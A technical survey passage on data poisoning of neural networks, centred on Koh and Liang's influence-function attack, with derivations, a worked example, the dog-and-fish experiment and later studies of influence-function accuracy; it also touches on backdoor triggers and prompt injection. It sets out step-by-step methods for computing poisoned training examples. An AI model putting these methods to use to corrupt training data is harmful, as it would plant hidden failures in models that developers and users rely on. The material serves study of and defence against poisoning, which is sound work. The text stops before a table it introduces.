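# Data Poisoning of Neural Networks since Koh and Liang (2017)

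## What is data poisoning?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. A spam filter learns from emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail, an image classifier from labelled photographs, and a large language model from text that its developer gathered mostly from the web. Someone who can add to those examples, or change a few of them, can influence what the model does without modifying the model directly. A *poison* is a training example that an attacker has added or altered.

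Research on data poisoning began in computer security in the 2000s, with attacks on small statistical models. Koh and Liang (2017) helped extend it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They computed changes to training images that were too small for a person to notice but flipped a network's prediction on a different image.

### How a network learns, and where the attacker gets in

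A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. For each training example $z = (x, y)$, an input with its correct label, a loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how wrong the network is. A confident right answer gives a loss near zero and a confident wrong answer gives a large one. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

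$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

There is no formula for the $\hat\theta$ of a deep network, so the training program finds it in small steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the loss on each one, which is the direction in parameter space that increases that loss fastest. It then averages the gradients, moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite the average, and repeats the process with the next batch.

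Training averages the gradients of all the examples, and poisoned examples count the same as clean ones. One poisoned example among a million moves the parameters very little, but the attacker chooses the direction. The attacker also often wants only a narrow change, such as a different answer on one photograph, which the rest of the data does little to prevent.

Supplying data is also much easier than breaking into a company's servers. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, pointed out that an attacker usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often contribute to the next one, since security firms collect malware samples for training from web repositories and decoy machines. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list three real cases of this kind in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US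 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. And someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which caused it to misclassify that family. These attacks were possible because all three systems kept learning from new submissions after release. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult in practice, because it requires some control over the training data.

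### What poisoning is not

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage when they occur and by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to corrupt the model's parameters.

In an adversarial example, the attacker alters an input to a trained model without changing its parameters. For instance, a sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Prompt injection also targets a trained model, in this case a language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process while in use, either directly in the prompt or in a document or web page that the application fetches. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The same web page could in principle serve as a prompt injection when a chatbot opens it and as poison if a developer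 later collects it for training.

Security researchers use the term *model poisoning* for attacks that manipulate the model directly rather than through its data. An attacker may upload a doctored model for others to download, or alter the training code, including its random number generator. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers reserve "poisoning" for changes to the data, while others use it for attacks in which the attacker trains the model with their own loss function and hands over the result. An attacker who runs the training can do much more than one who only adds examples to the data, so a successful model poisoning attack is weak evidence about what poisoned data alone can do.

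### Targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate attacks

A *targeted attack* aims to change the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker does not alter. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes VenoMave, an attack that makes a speech recognition system misclassify one particular person's utterance of one particular digit. The attack works through poisoned training data, so the speaker says the digit as usual.

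A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a *trigger*, which may be a pattern, a word or a phrase. Vassilev and colleagues count BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017) as the first backdoor attack by poisoning. In BadNets, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The classifier learns to associate the patch with that class, and then assigns any image with the patch to it. The attacker therefore needs access to the training data and, after training, to the model's input.

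An *indiscriminate attack*, also called an availability attack, lowers the model's overall accuracy. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 how to attack SpamBayes, an email filter, in this way. The attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages, until its owner has little reason to keep using it.

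The NIST taxonomy classes indiscriminate attacks as availability breakdowns, and targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations. This scheme draws on *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers. An indiscriminate attack usually shows up in the accuracy figures that any developer checks, but a model with one wrong answer or a dormant backdoor can pass the same checks. Researchers therefore judge targeted and backdoor attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and measure accuracy on ordinary inputs separately.

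Researchers don't always use these terms in the same way. In work on classifiers, as Fendley and colleagues note, "targeted" can also mean that the attacker wants one specific wrong label instead of any wrong label. The NIST taxonomy, in its chapter on generative models, gives an example of targeted poisoning in which a model fails on queries containing a trigger phrase, which is a backdoor by the definitions above. When comparing two results, checking what the attacker had to put into the input is safer than relying on the name of the attack.

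### What the attacker can change and know

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows and can do. Poisoning papers differ so much in their threat models that their success rates are often not comparable.

Some attackers add new examples to the training set. Others alter existing examples, usually within a limit, such as a maximum change per pixel, that keeps the alteration hard to see.

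Whether the attacker controls the labels matters even more. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that change only labels, only inputs, or both. A targeted attack is almost trivial for an attacker who controls the labels, since they can insert a few mislabelled examples that resemble the target. Most research on targeted attacks therefore assumes a *clean-label attack*, in which the poisons carry labels that a human checker would accept as correct. This assumption is realistic when someone other than the attacker labels the data. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-scanning platform, but antivirus software labels it. Inputs and labels are harder to separate for language models. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, usually on web data, the model learns to predict the next word of a text, so whoever writes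 the text supplies both the inputs and the correct answers.

Researchers usually classify attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know the training data, the architecture and the training settings, black-box attackers know almost nothing, and others fall in between. White-box results describe the worst case. An attacker with less information can train a substitute model on similar data and compute poisons against it, hoping they also work on the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues found that most black-box poisoning works this way. They also pointed out an assumption that earlier papers had left unstated: many attacks require the attacker to know in advance the exact input that the model should get wrong, and should not be expected to work on other inputs, even of the same class.

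The effect of a poison also depends on which part of training the attacker reaches. The victim may train a network from scratch, starting with random parameters, or fine-tune a pretrained network by adjusting it on a smaller dataset. In the version of fine-tuning that Cinà and colleagues describe, only the final layer changes. Fewer clean examples then counteract the poison, and it has far fewer parameters to shift, so success in this setting is weak evidence that an attack would work on a network trained from scratch. For language models, fine-tuning on instructions and on human preferences belongs to *post-training*, the stages that follow pretraining.

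The *poison count* is the number of poisons in the training data, and the *poisoning rate* is their share of all training examples or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text). A count of 100 is a rate of 1% in a dataset of 10,000 examples and 0.0001% in one of 100 million. An attacker needs proportionally more poisons for a larger dataset if success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the count.

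### The attacker's optimisation problem

An attacker who controls labels can often manage with crude poisons. Under tighter limits the attacker has to compute them, and that computation contains the victim's training as a smaller problem inside it. Let $D$ be the clean training examples, $P$ the poisons, and $\mathcal{C}$ the collection of poison sets that the threat model allows. For a targeted attack, let $x_t$ be the chosen input and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label that the attacker wants the model to give it. Following the formulation of Goldblum and colleagues, the attacker's task is

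$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L\big((x_t, y_{\text{adv}}), \hat\theta(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D \cup P|} \sum_{z \in D \cup P} L(z, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training by a victim who does not know that $P$ is there. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses $P$ so that the trained network has a low loss on the target paired with the wrong label, and therefore gives the wrong answer. Together, the two parts form the *bilevel problem*. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker instead maximises the average loss on clean examples held back from training. For a backdoor, the attacker minimises the average loss over inputs that carry the trigger, each paired with the attacker's label.

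$P$ is hard to optimize because it affects the attacker's objective only through $\hat\theta(P)$. To improve a poison step by step, the attacker has to know how changing it would change the trained parameters.

The earliest attacks did not use gradients. In 2006 Perdisci and colleagues used fake network traffic to mislead Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for internet worms, and the attack on the SpamBayes spam filter used carefully chosen words. Biggio and colleagues used gradients to attack a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They took a single example, flipped its label, and moved it through the input space in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss on held-out data. After every step they updated the classifier to its new optimum. They could do this because the optimum of a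 support vector machine shifts smoothly as one training point moves, and the shift can be calculated with a formula.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The error was much lower when they had flipped the point's label but not yet moved it. Although the attack added only one point, the training set was so small that this was a poisoning rate of about 1%. They also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they called generally unrealistic.

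Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, stated the bilevel problem in general form, with a second term in the attacker's objective for the effort of changing the data, and solved it for convex learners. A convex training loss is shaped like a bowl, so that every low point is as low as any other. Write $O(P, \theta)$ for the victim's training loss. At the bottom of the bowl its gradient is zero, $\nabla_\theta O(P, \hat\theta) = 0$, and this must remain true when the poisons change slightly. In the simplest case, where the learner has no side constraints, differentiating the equation with respect to $P$ gives the missing quantity:

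$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial P} = -H^{-1} \, \frac{\partial}{\partial P} \nabla_\theta O(P, \hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The sharper the curve, the less a single training point can move the parameters in that direction, because moving them raises the loss on the rest of the data more.

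In one demonstration, Mei and Zhu used 101 years of records of how long Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen. A straight line fitted to the records slopes downward, a sign of warming, and the hypothetical attacker wanted to make it flat. When the penalty for each change was its square, the best attack altered every year's figure, while a penalty equal to the absolute size of the change led to a large change in a single year. Both attacks flattened the line, but an analyst checking for outliers would be much more likely to notice the second.

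This method breaks down for deep networks. The loss surface has many minima, so $\hat\theta(P)$ is no longer uniquely defined, and training generally stops before it reaches any of them exactly. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or its inverse may describe a point that is not a minimum. Even where the mathematics holds, size is a problem. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ examples and $p$ parameters. A network with a million parameters is small by present standards, but its Hessian has a trillion entries and the $p^3$ term alone is $10^{18}$. Retraining for each candidate poison is impractical for similar reasons, and Mei and Zhu note that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the problems grow.

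However, an attacker does not need the exact optimum, only poisons that work, and knowing roughly which way the parameters would move may be enough to find them. Koh and Liang estimated this with the *influence function*, a tool from statistics that approximates, without retraining, how a small change to one training example changes the trained model.

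## How did Koh and Liang turn influence functions into an attack?

Influence functions come from robust statistics. Around 1980, researchers such as Cook and Weisberg used them to find single observations with an outsized effect on a fitted model. The datasets were tiny. For example, one that Koh and Liang mention had 24 observations and a model with 10 parameters. Koh and Liang wanted to do the same for neural networks, and most of their paper is about tracing predictions back to the training examples behind them and finding mislabelled data. The attack uses the same calculation, because computing how each pixel of a training image affects a prediction also shows which way to change that pixel to make the prediction worse.

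### From reweighting an example to moving it

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang assume that $R$ is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum and its Hessian $H$ has an inverse there. Now give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[ R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) \big]$$

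At the new minimum the gradient must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the distance that the parameters have moved. The first term is approximately $H\Delta$, because $\nabla R$ is zero at $\hat\theta$ and $H$ describes how fast it changes nearby. In the second term $\hat\theta$ can stand in for $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, since the resulting error is only of order $\epsilon^2$. That leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, and so

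$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence of upweighting $z$ on the parameters. Deleting $z$ is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the formula also predicts the effect of a deletion without retraining. Koh and Liang tested such predictions on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They took a test image that the model got wrong, removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, and retrained the model each time. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes.

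A poisoner with access to $z = (x, y)$ would sooner alter it than delete it. Suppose the attacker replaces it with $z_\delta = (x + \delta, y)$, which has a slightly different input and the same label. This is the same as taking a weight of $1/n$ away from $z$ and giving it to $z_\delta$, so the parameters move by the difference between the two influences:

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]$$

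If $\delta$ is small, the bracket is approximately $[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)]\,\delta$. The matrix of mixed derivatives $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ has a row for each parameter and a column for each pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which that parameter's gradient changes with that pixel. The attacker cares about the loss on a chosen test example, so the last step is to multiply by the gradient of that loss:

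$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\, \delta$$

Everything in front of $\delta$ multiplies out to one number per pixel of the training image. Call this list of numbers $g$. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss on the test image, and a negative entry means that darkening it does. (Koh and Liang leave the $1/n$ out of their definition and restore it later. The attack uses only the signs of $g$, so the factor makes no difference there.)

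### Why the inverse Hessian matters

Most of the factors are easy to interpret. The mixed derivatives describe how changing a training image's pixels changes its pull on the parameters. The gradient of the test loss determines how much the resulting parameter change hurts the target. The factor $1/n$ appears because each example contributes only one $n$th of the average training loss. To first order, the effect of several similar poisons therefore grows with the poisoning rate.

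The inverse Hessian converts a pull on the parameters into a movement. Suppose a linear classifier has two features. The training examples vary widely in the first and hardly at all in the second, so the loss is 100 times as sharply curved along the first weight as along the second. The same pull then moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, because changing the second weight barely affects the predictions on the other examples. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

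For logistic regression the pieces are visible in one line. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the influence of upweighting a training example on the test loss is

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$$

Here $\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label for the training example. It is close to zero when the model classifies the example correctly with high confidence, so such examples have much less influence than uncertain ones. The last factor compares the two inputs, giving extra weight to directions in which the training data vary little.

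Koh and Liang tested leaving the inverse Hessian out of the influence calculation, using a model that separates the digits 1 and 7. For a test image of a 7, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so any two images have a non-negative inner product. With the inverse Hessian included, many training images of a 7 were harmful to the prediction. An attacker who altered the training images most similar to the target would therefore often choose the wrong ones.

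### An example by hand

Take the model $y = \theta x$, a line through the origin, and fit it by least squares to the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). All three lie on the line with slope 1, so $\hat\theta = 1$. Now move the third input from 3 to 3.1 and leave its $y$ value at 3.

With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$, the gradient for one point is $(\theta x - y)x$, and the second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $x^2$. The Hessian is the average of the second derivatives, $(1 + 4 + 9)/3 = 14/3$. The mixed derivative is $2\theta x - y$, which at the third point equals $6 - 3 = 3$. The formula predicts

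$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{14}\cdot 3 \cdot 0.1 = -0.0214$$

Refitting the line gives $\theta = 14.3/14.61 = 0.9788$, a shift of $-0.0212$. The prediction is off by about 1%.

Suppose the attacker wants to increase the loss on a test point with input 4 and true value 5. The original line predicts 4, so the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is $(4-5)\cdot 4 = -4$. Multiplying this gradient by the predicted shift gives a predicted increase in the loss of 0.0857. The actual increase after refitting is 0.0885.

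Deleting the third point would have had no effect. It sits exactly on the line, so its gradient is zero, and so is its influence when upweighted. The attacker can use the point only by moving it.

Moving the input all the way to 6 is a large change. The table compares the refitted slope with two predictions, one from the small-$\delta$ formula and one from the earlier version, which uses the full difference between the two gradients.

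| Third input moved to | Small-$\delta$ formula | Full gradient difference | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | −0.0214 | −0.0221 | −0.0212 |
| 6 | −0.643 | −1.286 | −0.439 |

The small-$\delta$ formula now overstates the shift by nearly half, giving 9/14 where the right answer is 18/41. It treats the pull of the moved point as growing linearly, which makes the numerator 9 instead of 18, and it keeps the old sum of squared inputs, 14, as the denominator, although moving the point has raised that sum to 41. Using the full gradient difference corrects only the numerator, and the resulting estimate, 18/14, is even further off. Koh and Liang point out that this version applies to changes of any size, including changes to discrete data such as words, but its estimate can be poor when the altered point makes up a large part of the data, as it does here.

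### Avoiding the matrix

For a real network, $H$ is too large to store, let alone invert. But the formula uses $H^{-1}$ only in the product $s = H^{-1}v$, where $v = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the test loss. The vector $s$ has one entry per parameter and is the solution of $Hs = v$.

A program can solve that equation if it can multiply $H$ by any given vector, and Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to do this without forming $H$. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of that vector:

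$$Hu = \frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\hat\theta + tu)\Big|_{t=0}$$

Comparing the gradients at two nearby points gives a fair approximation of the Hessian-vector product. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in ordinary training, gives the exact product. For a single training example, this takes about as long as computing the gradient.

Koh and Liang used two methods to get from these products to $s$. Conjugate gradients, a standard algorithm, starts from a guess and improves it with one Hessian-vector product per step. An exact solution can take as many steps as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through the whole training set, though, which is slow when the set is large. The second method, from Agarwal and colleagues, draws one random training example per step. It starts with $s_0 = v$ and repeats

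$$s_j = v + (I - H_j)\,s_{j-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the example drawn at step $j$. On average $H_j$ equals $H$. Once $s$ settles down, the two sides balance only if $Hs = v$, which is the equation to be solved. The loss has to be scaled so that its curvature is never greater than 1, because otherwise the series may not converge. The steps are noisy, so Koh and Liang averaged several runs. On the digits model, 10 runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate results, which is fewer draws than there were training images. That model had 7,840 parameters, and its full Hessian would have had about 61 million entries.

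The attacker has to compute $s$ only once per target for a given set of trained parameters, and can then use it for every training image. The attacker also doesn't have to form the matrix of mixed derivatives. The product of $s$ with the gradient on a training image, $s^\top \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the pixels gives $g$ up to the factor $-1/n$.

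### The attack on dogs and fish

The attack starts with an unaltered training image $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$, and repeats one update:

$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \Pi\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g)\big)$$

Each step changes every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss on the target. Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense because each pixel has its own small limit, so even a pixel with a tiny effect should move as far as it can. An image has enough pixels for these effects to add up. Researchers already used similar steps to make adversarial examples, and Koh and Liang describe their method as the training-set version.

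The projection $\Pi$ then pulls the image back within the limit. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, while the network calculates with finer fractions. $\Pi$ keeps every value close enough to the original that it still rounds to the same level, so nobody can see the change. Taken literally, this also means that saving the poisoned image as an ordinary 8-bit file would restore the original. An attacker would therefore have to deliver the data in a more precise format.

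After each update, the attacker retrains the model and computes $g$ again. This addresses the failure in the worked example, where the slope of the line falls by 0.214 per unit that the point moves when its input is 3, but by only 0.091 when its input is 6. One large step based on the first rate would therefore mispredict the slope. Taking small steps and retraining after each one avoids this error because every step starts from the true parameters.

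Koh and Liang tried this on Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on a large collection of photographs. They froze all its layers except the last and trained that one to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They tried to flip each of those 591 predictions separately, starting from a clean training set every time. Each attack altered training images over 100 rounds of updating and retraining, with a step size of 0.02.

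| Altered training images | Poisoning rate | Test images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,800 | 0.06% | 57% (335 of 591) |
| 2 of 1,800 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 of 1,800 | 0.56% | all but one |

The labels stayed as they were, and they were as right or wrong as before, so this was a clean-label attack.

A single poisoned image could also affect several targets. Koh and Liang took 30 photographs of Koh's dog in different poses and places, and altered one training image to raise the average loss over all of them. This flipped 16 of the 30 predictions. The altered image contained both a dog and a fish. The model's confidence on it was 77%, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. This fits the logistic regression formula, in which examples with a high loss have the most influence. Ambiguous and mislabelled images are therefore good candidates for poisoning, and web datasets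 contain many of both.

Koh and Liang also measured how far the poisoned images had moved from the originals. In pixels, the change was less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the output of the network's last feature layer, which feeds the trained layer, the change was about as large as that average distance. A defender might therefore detect the poisoned images by comparing their features, even though a person looking at them would notice nothing.

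The altered images tended to move in feature space along directions in which the training data vary little, as one would expect from the inverse Hessian. The model overfits along such a direction to fit the altered image, and as a result misclassifies the target. Inception's last feature layer has 2,048 values, more than there were training images, so in some directions the clean data did not constrain the model at all. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples. They also suggested that developers use the size of $g$ to measure how vulnerable a model is.

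### How much the experiment proved

Koh and Liang called their result the first proof of concept that visually indistinguishable changes to training data could be used to attack an otherwise accurate neural network. The claim is fair, but almost every condition favoured the attacker.

Most importantly, the victim trained only the last layer. Training one layer on top of fixed features is logistic regression, which is a convex problem, so the assumptions behind the influence function held and retraining led to essentially the same solution each time. Because the other layers were frozen, the attacker could also work out in advance how an invisible change in pixels would produce a large change in features. If all the layers had been trained, the features would have shifted as the network trained on the poisoned data.

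A later test suggests that this setting is easy to attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested a different clean-label attack on the same dog and fish data, again training only the last layer. One poisoned dog image was enough to make the network misclassify each of the first 10 fish images tried, and accuracy on other images stayed at 82%. The comparison is loose because the network was smaller and the limits on changes to the images may have been different.

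The attacker also knew the training images, the frozen network, the training procedure and the exact photograph to be misclassified. The attack required this knowledge because it retrained the victim's model after every step. Koh and Liang did not test whether their poisons worked on a model trained with different data or a different network.

### The same attack in other words

Koh and Liang state that their attack is "mathematically equivalent" to the earlier gradient-based attacks of Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu. Those earlier papers do not mention influence and start instead from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the equations that hold at the optimum of a constrained problem. Without constraints, these conditions reduce to the gradient being zero. Mei and Zhu differentiate that equation to find how the parameters respond to a change in the poisons. If the training loss is the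 average loss and the attacker changes only one input, $x$, the losses on the other examples drop out of that derivative because they do not contain $x$. The result is $-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, the same expression that the influence function gives for a small change. Mei and Zhu also use the same loop of taking a step, projecting the data back into the allowed set and retraining.

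The equivalence applies to this derivative, but the attacks that use it have different goals. Biggio and colleagues maximised the error on held-out data, Mei and Zhu steered the model towards chosen parameters, and Koh and Liang raised the loss on particular test images. Support vector machines need extra care because their loss has a kink where the second derivative does not exist. Biggio and colleagues handled this by tracking which training points lie on the margin. Koh and Liang found that influence functions applied directly to such a loss badly overestimated the effect of removing a point. After they replaced the kink with a smooth curve, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.95.

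So the derivative was not new in 2017, but Hessian-vector products made it practical to compute for larger models. The poisons also became invisible, whereas Biggio and colleagues had to change their digits visibly. The influence function probably had little to do with the invisibility. Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that worked on raw pixels, so a small change to the image was also a small change to the classifier's input. In the dog and fish experiment, the frozen layers magnified small changes to the image.

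In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues classed all three attacks as implicit differentiation and considered the approach too computationally demanding for neural networks and deep learning. This is compatible with the dog and fish result, because Koh and Liang trained only a linear classifier in Inception. In *Infusion* (2026), Rosser, Kirk and colleagues applied the formula to small networks without frozen layers, though according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) it reliably changed behaviour only in image models.

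## Do influence-based attacks work on deep networks?

Influence functions can guide an attack on a small image classifier even when the victim trains every layer. But the effect fades if the network trains on the poisons for longer, and in language models such attacks have so far done little more than shift probabilities slightly. Most of the relevant research tests whether influence functions correctly predict how a deep network responds to a change in its training data, rather than testing attacks. An attacker has to know that response before choosing an edit.

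### Which assumptions fail

The influence formula assumes a strictly convex loss, training that has reached the minimum, and a change small enough for a linear approximation. A model with only two parameters can already violate these assumptions. Take $y = abx$, which passes the input through two layers with one weight each, and fit it to the single point (1,1). The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, so every pair of weights with $ab = 1$ is a minimum. At $a = b = 1$ the Hessian is

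$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse because the loss stays flat when one weight grows and the other shrinks to match. A large network has many flat directions, and the minimum it reaches depends on its random starting parameters.

Now suppose training stops early, at $a = b = 0.5$, and the point then gets a little extra weight in the loss. Further training would raise both $a$ and $b$ to fit the point better. But the curvature of the loss is −0.25 in the direction where both grow together. The influence formula divides by this negative number and predicts that both will fall. Koh and Liang guarded against such cases with *damping*, adding a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes all the curvatures positive if $\lambda$ is large enough.

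The linear approximation is a separate problem. It failed for the fitted line when one point moved far, and in a deep network it is also less accurate when the attacker edits more examples or the loss is more sharply curved.

### How far off the estimates were

Koh and Liang had successfully tested their estimates on one network without frozen layers, but it had only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. They removed these training images one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps, and compared the change in the test image's loss with the predicted change.

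The table gives their rank correlations for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A value of 1 means the estimates put the training images in the right order, and 0 means the estimated order is unrelated to the right one. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, which makes the loss behave more like a convex one.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
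|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the estimates got steadily worse as the networks got deeper. Weight decay improved the estimates for every network on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 the estimates for three of the five networks were better without it. Each number comes from a single test image, so the exact values are uncertain.

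Approximating the inverse Hessian causes only part of the error. Basu and colleagues also trained tiny networks on a dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. Widening such a network from 8 units to 50 still lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried. But retraining was itself an unreliable measure here. When they trained the original network for two more epochs (full passes through the data) without removing any photographs, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

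### The quantity that influence functions approximate

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that comparing the estimates with retraining was a mistake to begin with. They traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, while an influence function describes changes near the parameters that training has already reached.
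- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and retraining does not.
- If training stopped before the minimum, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The influence function is a linear approximation.
- The numerical method only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

They measured each source of the mismatch in networks for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training caused most of the mismatch. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the numerical method were at least ten times smaller.

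They therefore defined a quantity that already includes the three large differences, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not it converged, and let $h_\theta(x)$ be the network's output. The PBRF gives the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(h_\theta(x_i), h_{\theta_s}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

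Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence. Write $\ell_i(u)$ for the loss on training example $i$ when the network's output is $u$. Then

$$D_i(u,v) = \ell_i(u) - \ell_i(v) - \nabla \ell_i(v)^\top (u-v)$$

For the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(u-y_i)^2$, this simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(u-v)^2$, which depends only on the distance between the new output and the old one, not on the correct label. The sum therefore penalises any change in the predictions on the training data, the last term penalises any change in the parameters, and the middle term gives $z$ extra weight. The PBRF describes how the network would change if it learned a little more from $z$ while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

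When $\epsilon$ is zero, $\theta_s$ solves this problem by construction, so nobody has to assume that training converged. The same derivation as before then gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_s), \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

$J_i$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The matrix $G$, known as the Gauss-Newton Hessian, never has negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the common losses are. In the two-weight model at $a = b = 0.5$, $G$ gives a curvature of +0.5 in the direction where the ordinary Hessian gives −0.25, so the estimate now has the right sign.

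Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with all three alternatives on handwritten digits, removing 20 random training images one at a time. The table shows Pearson correlations between the estimated and actual changes in test loss.

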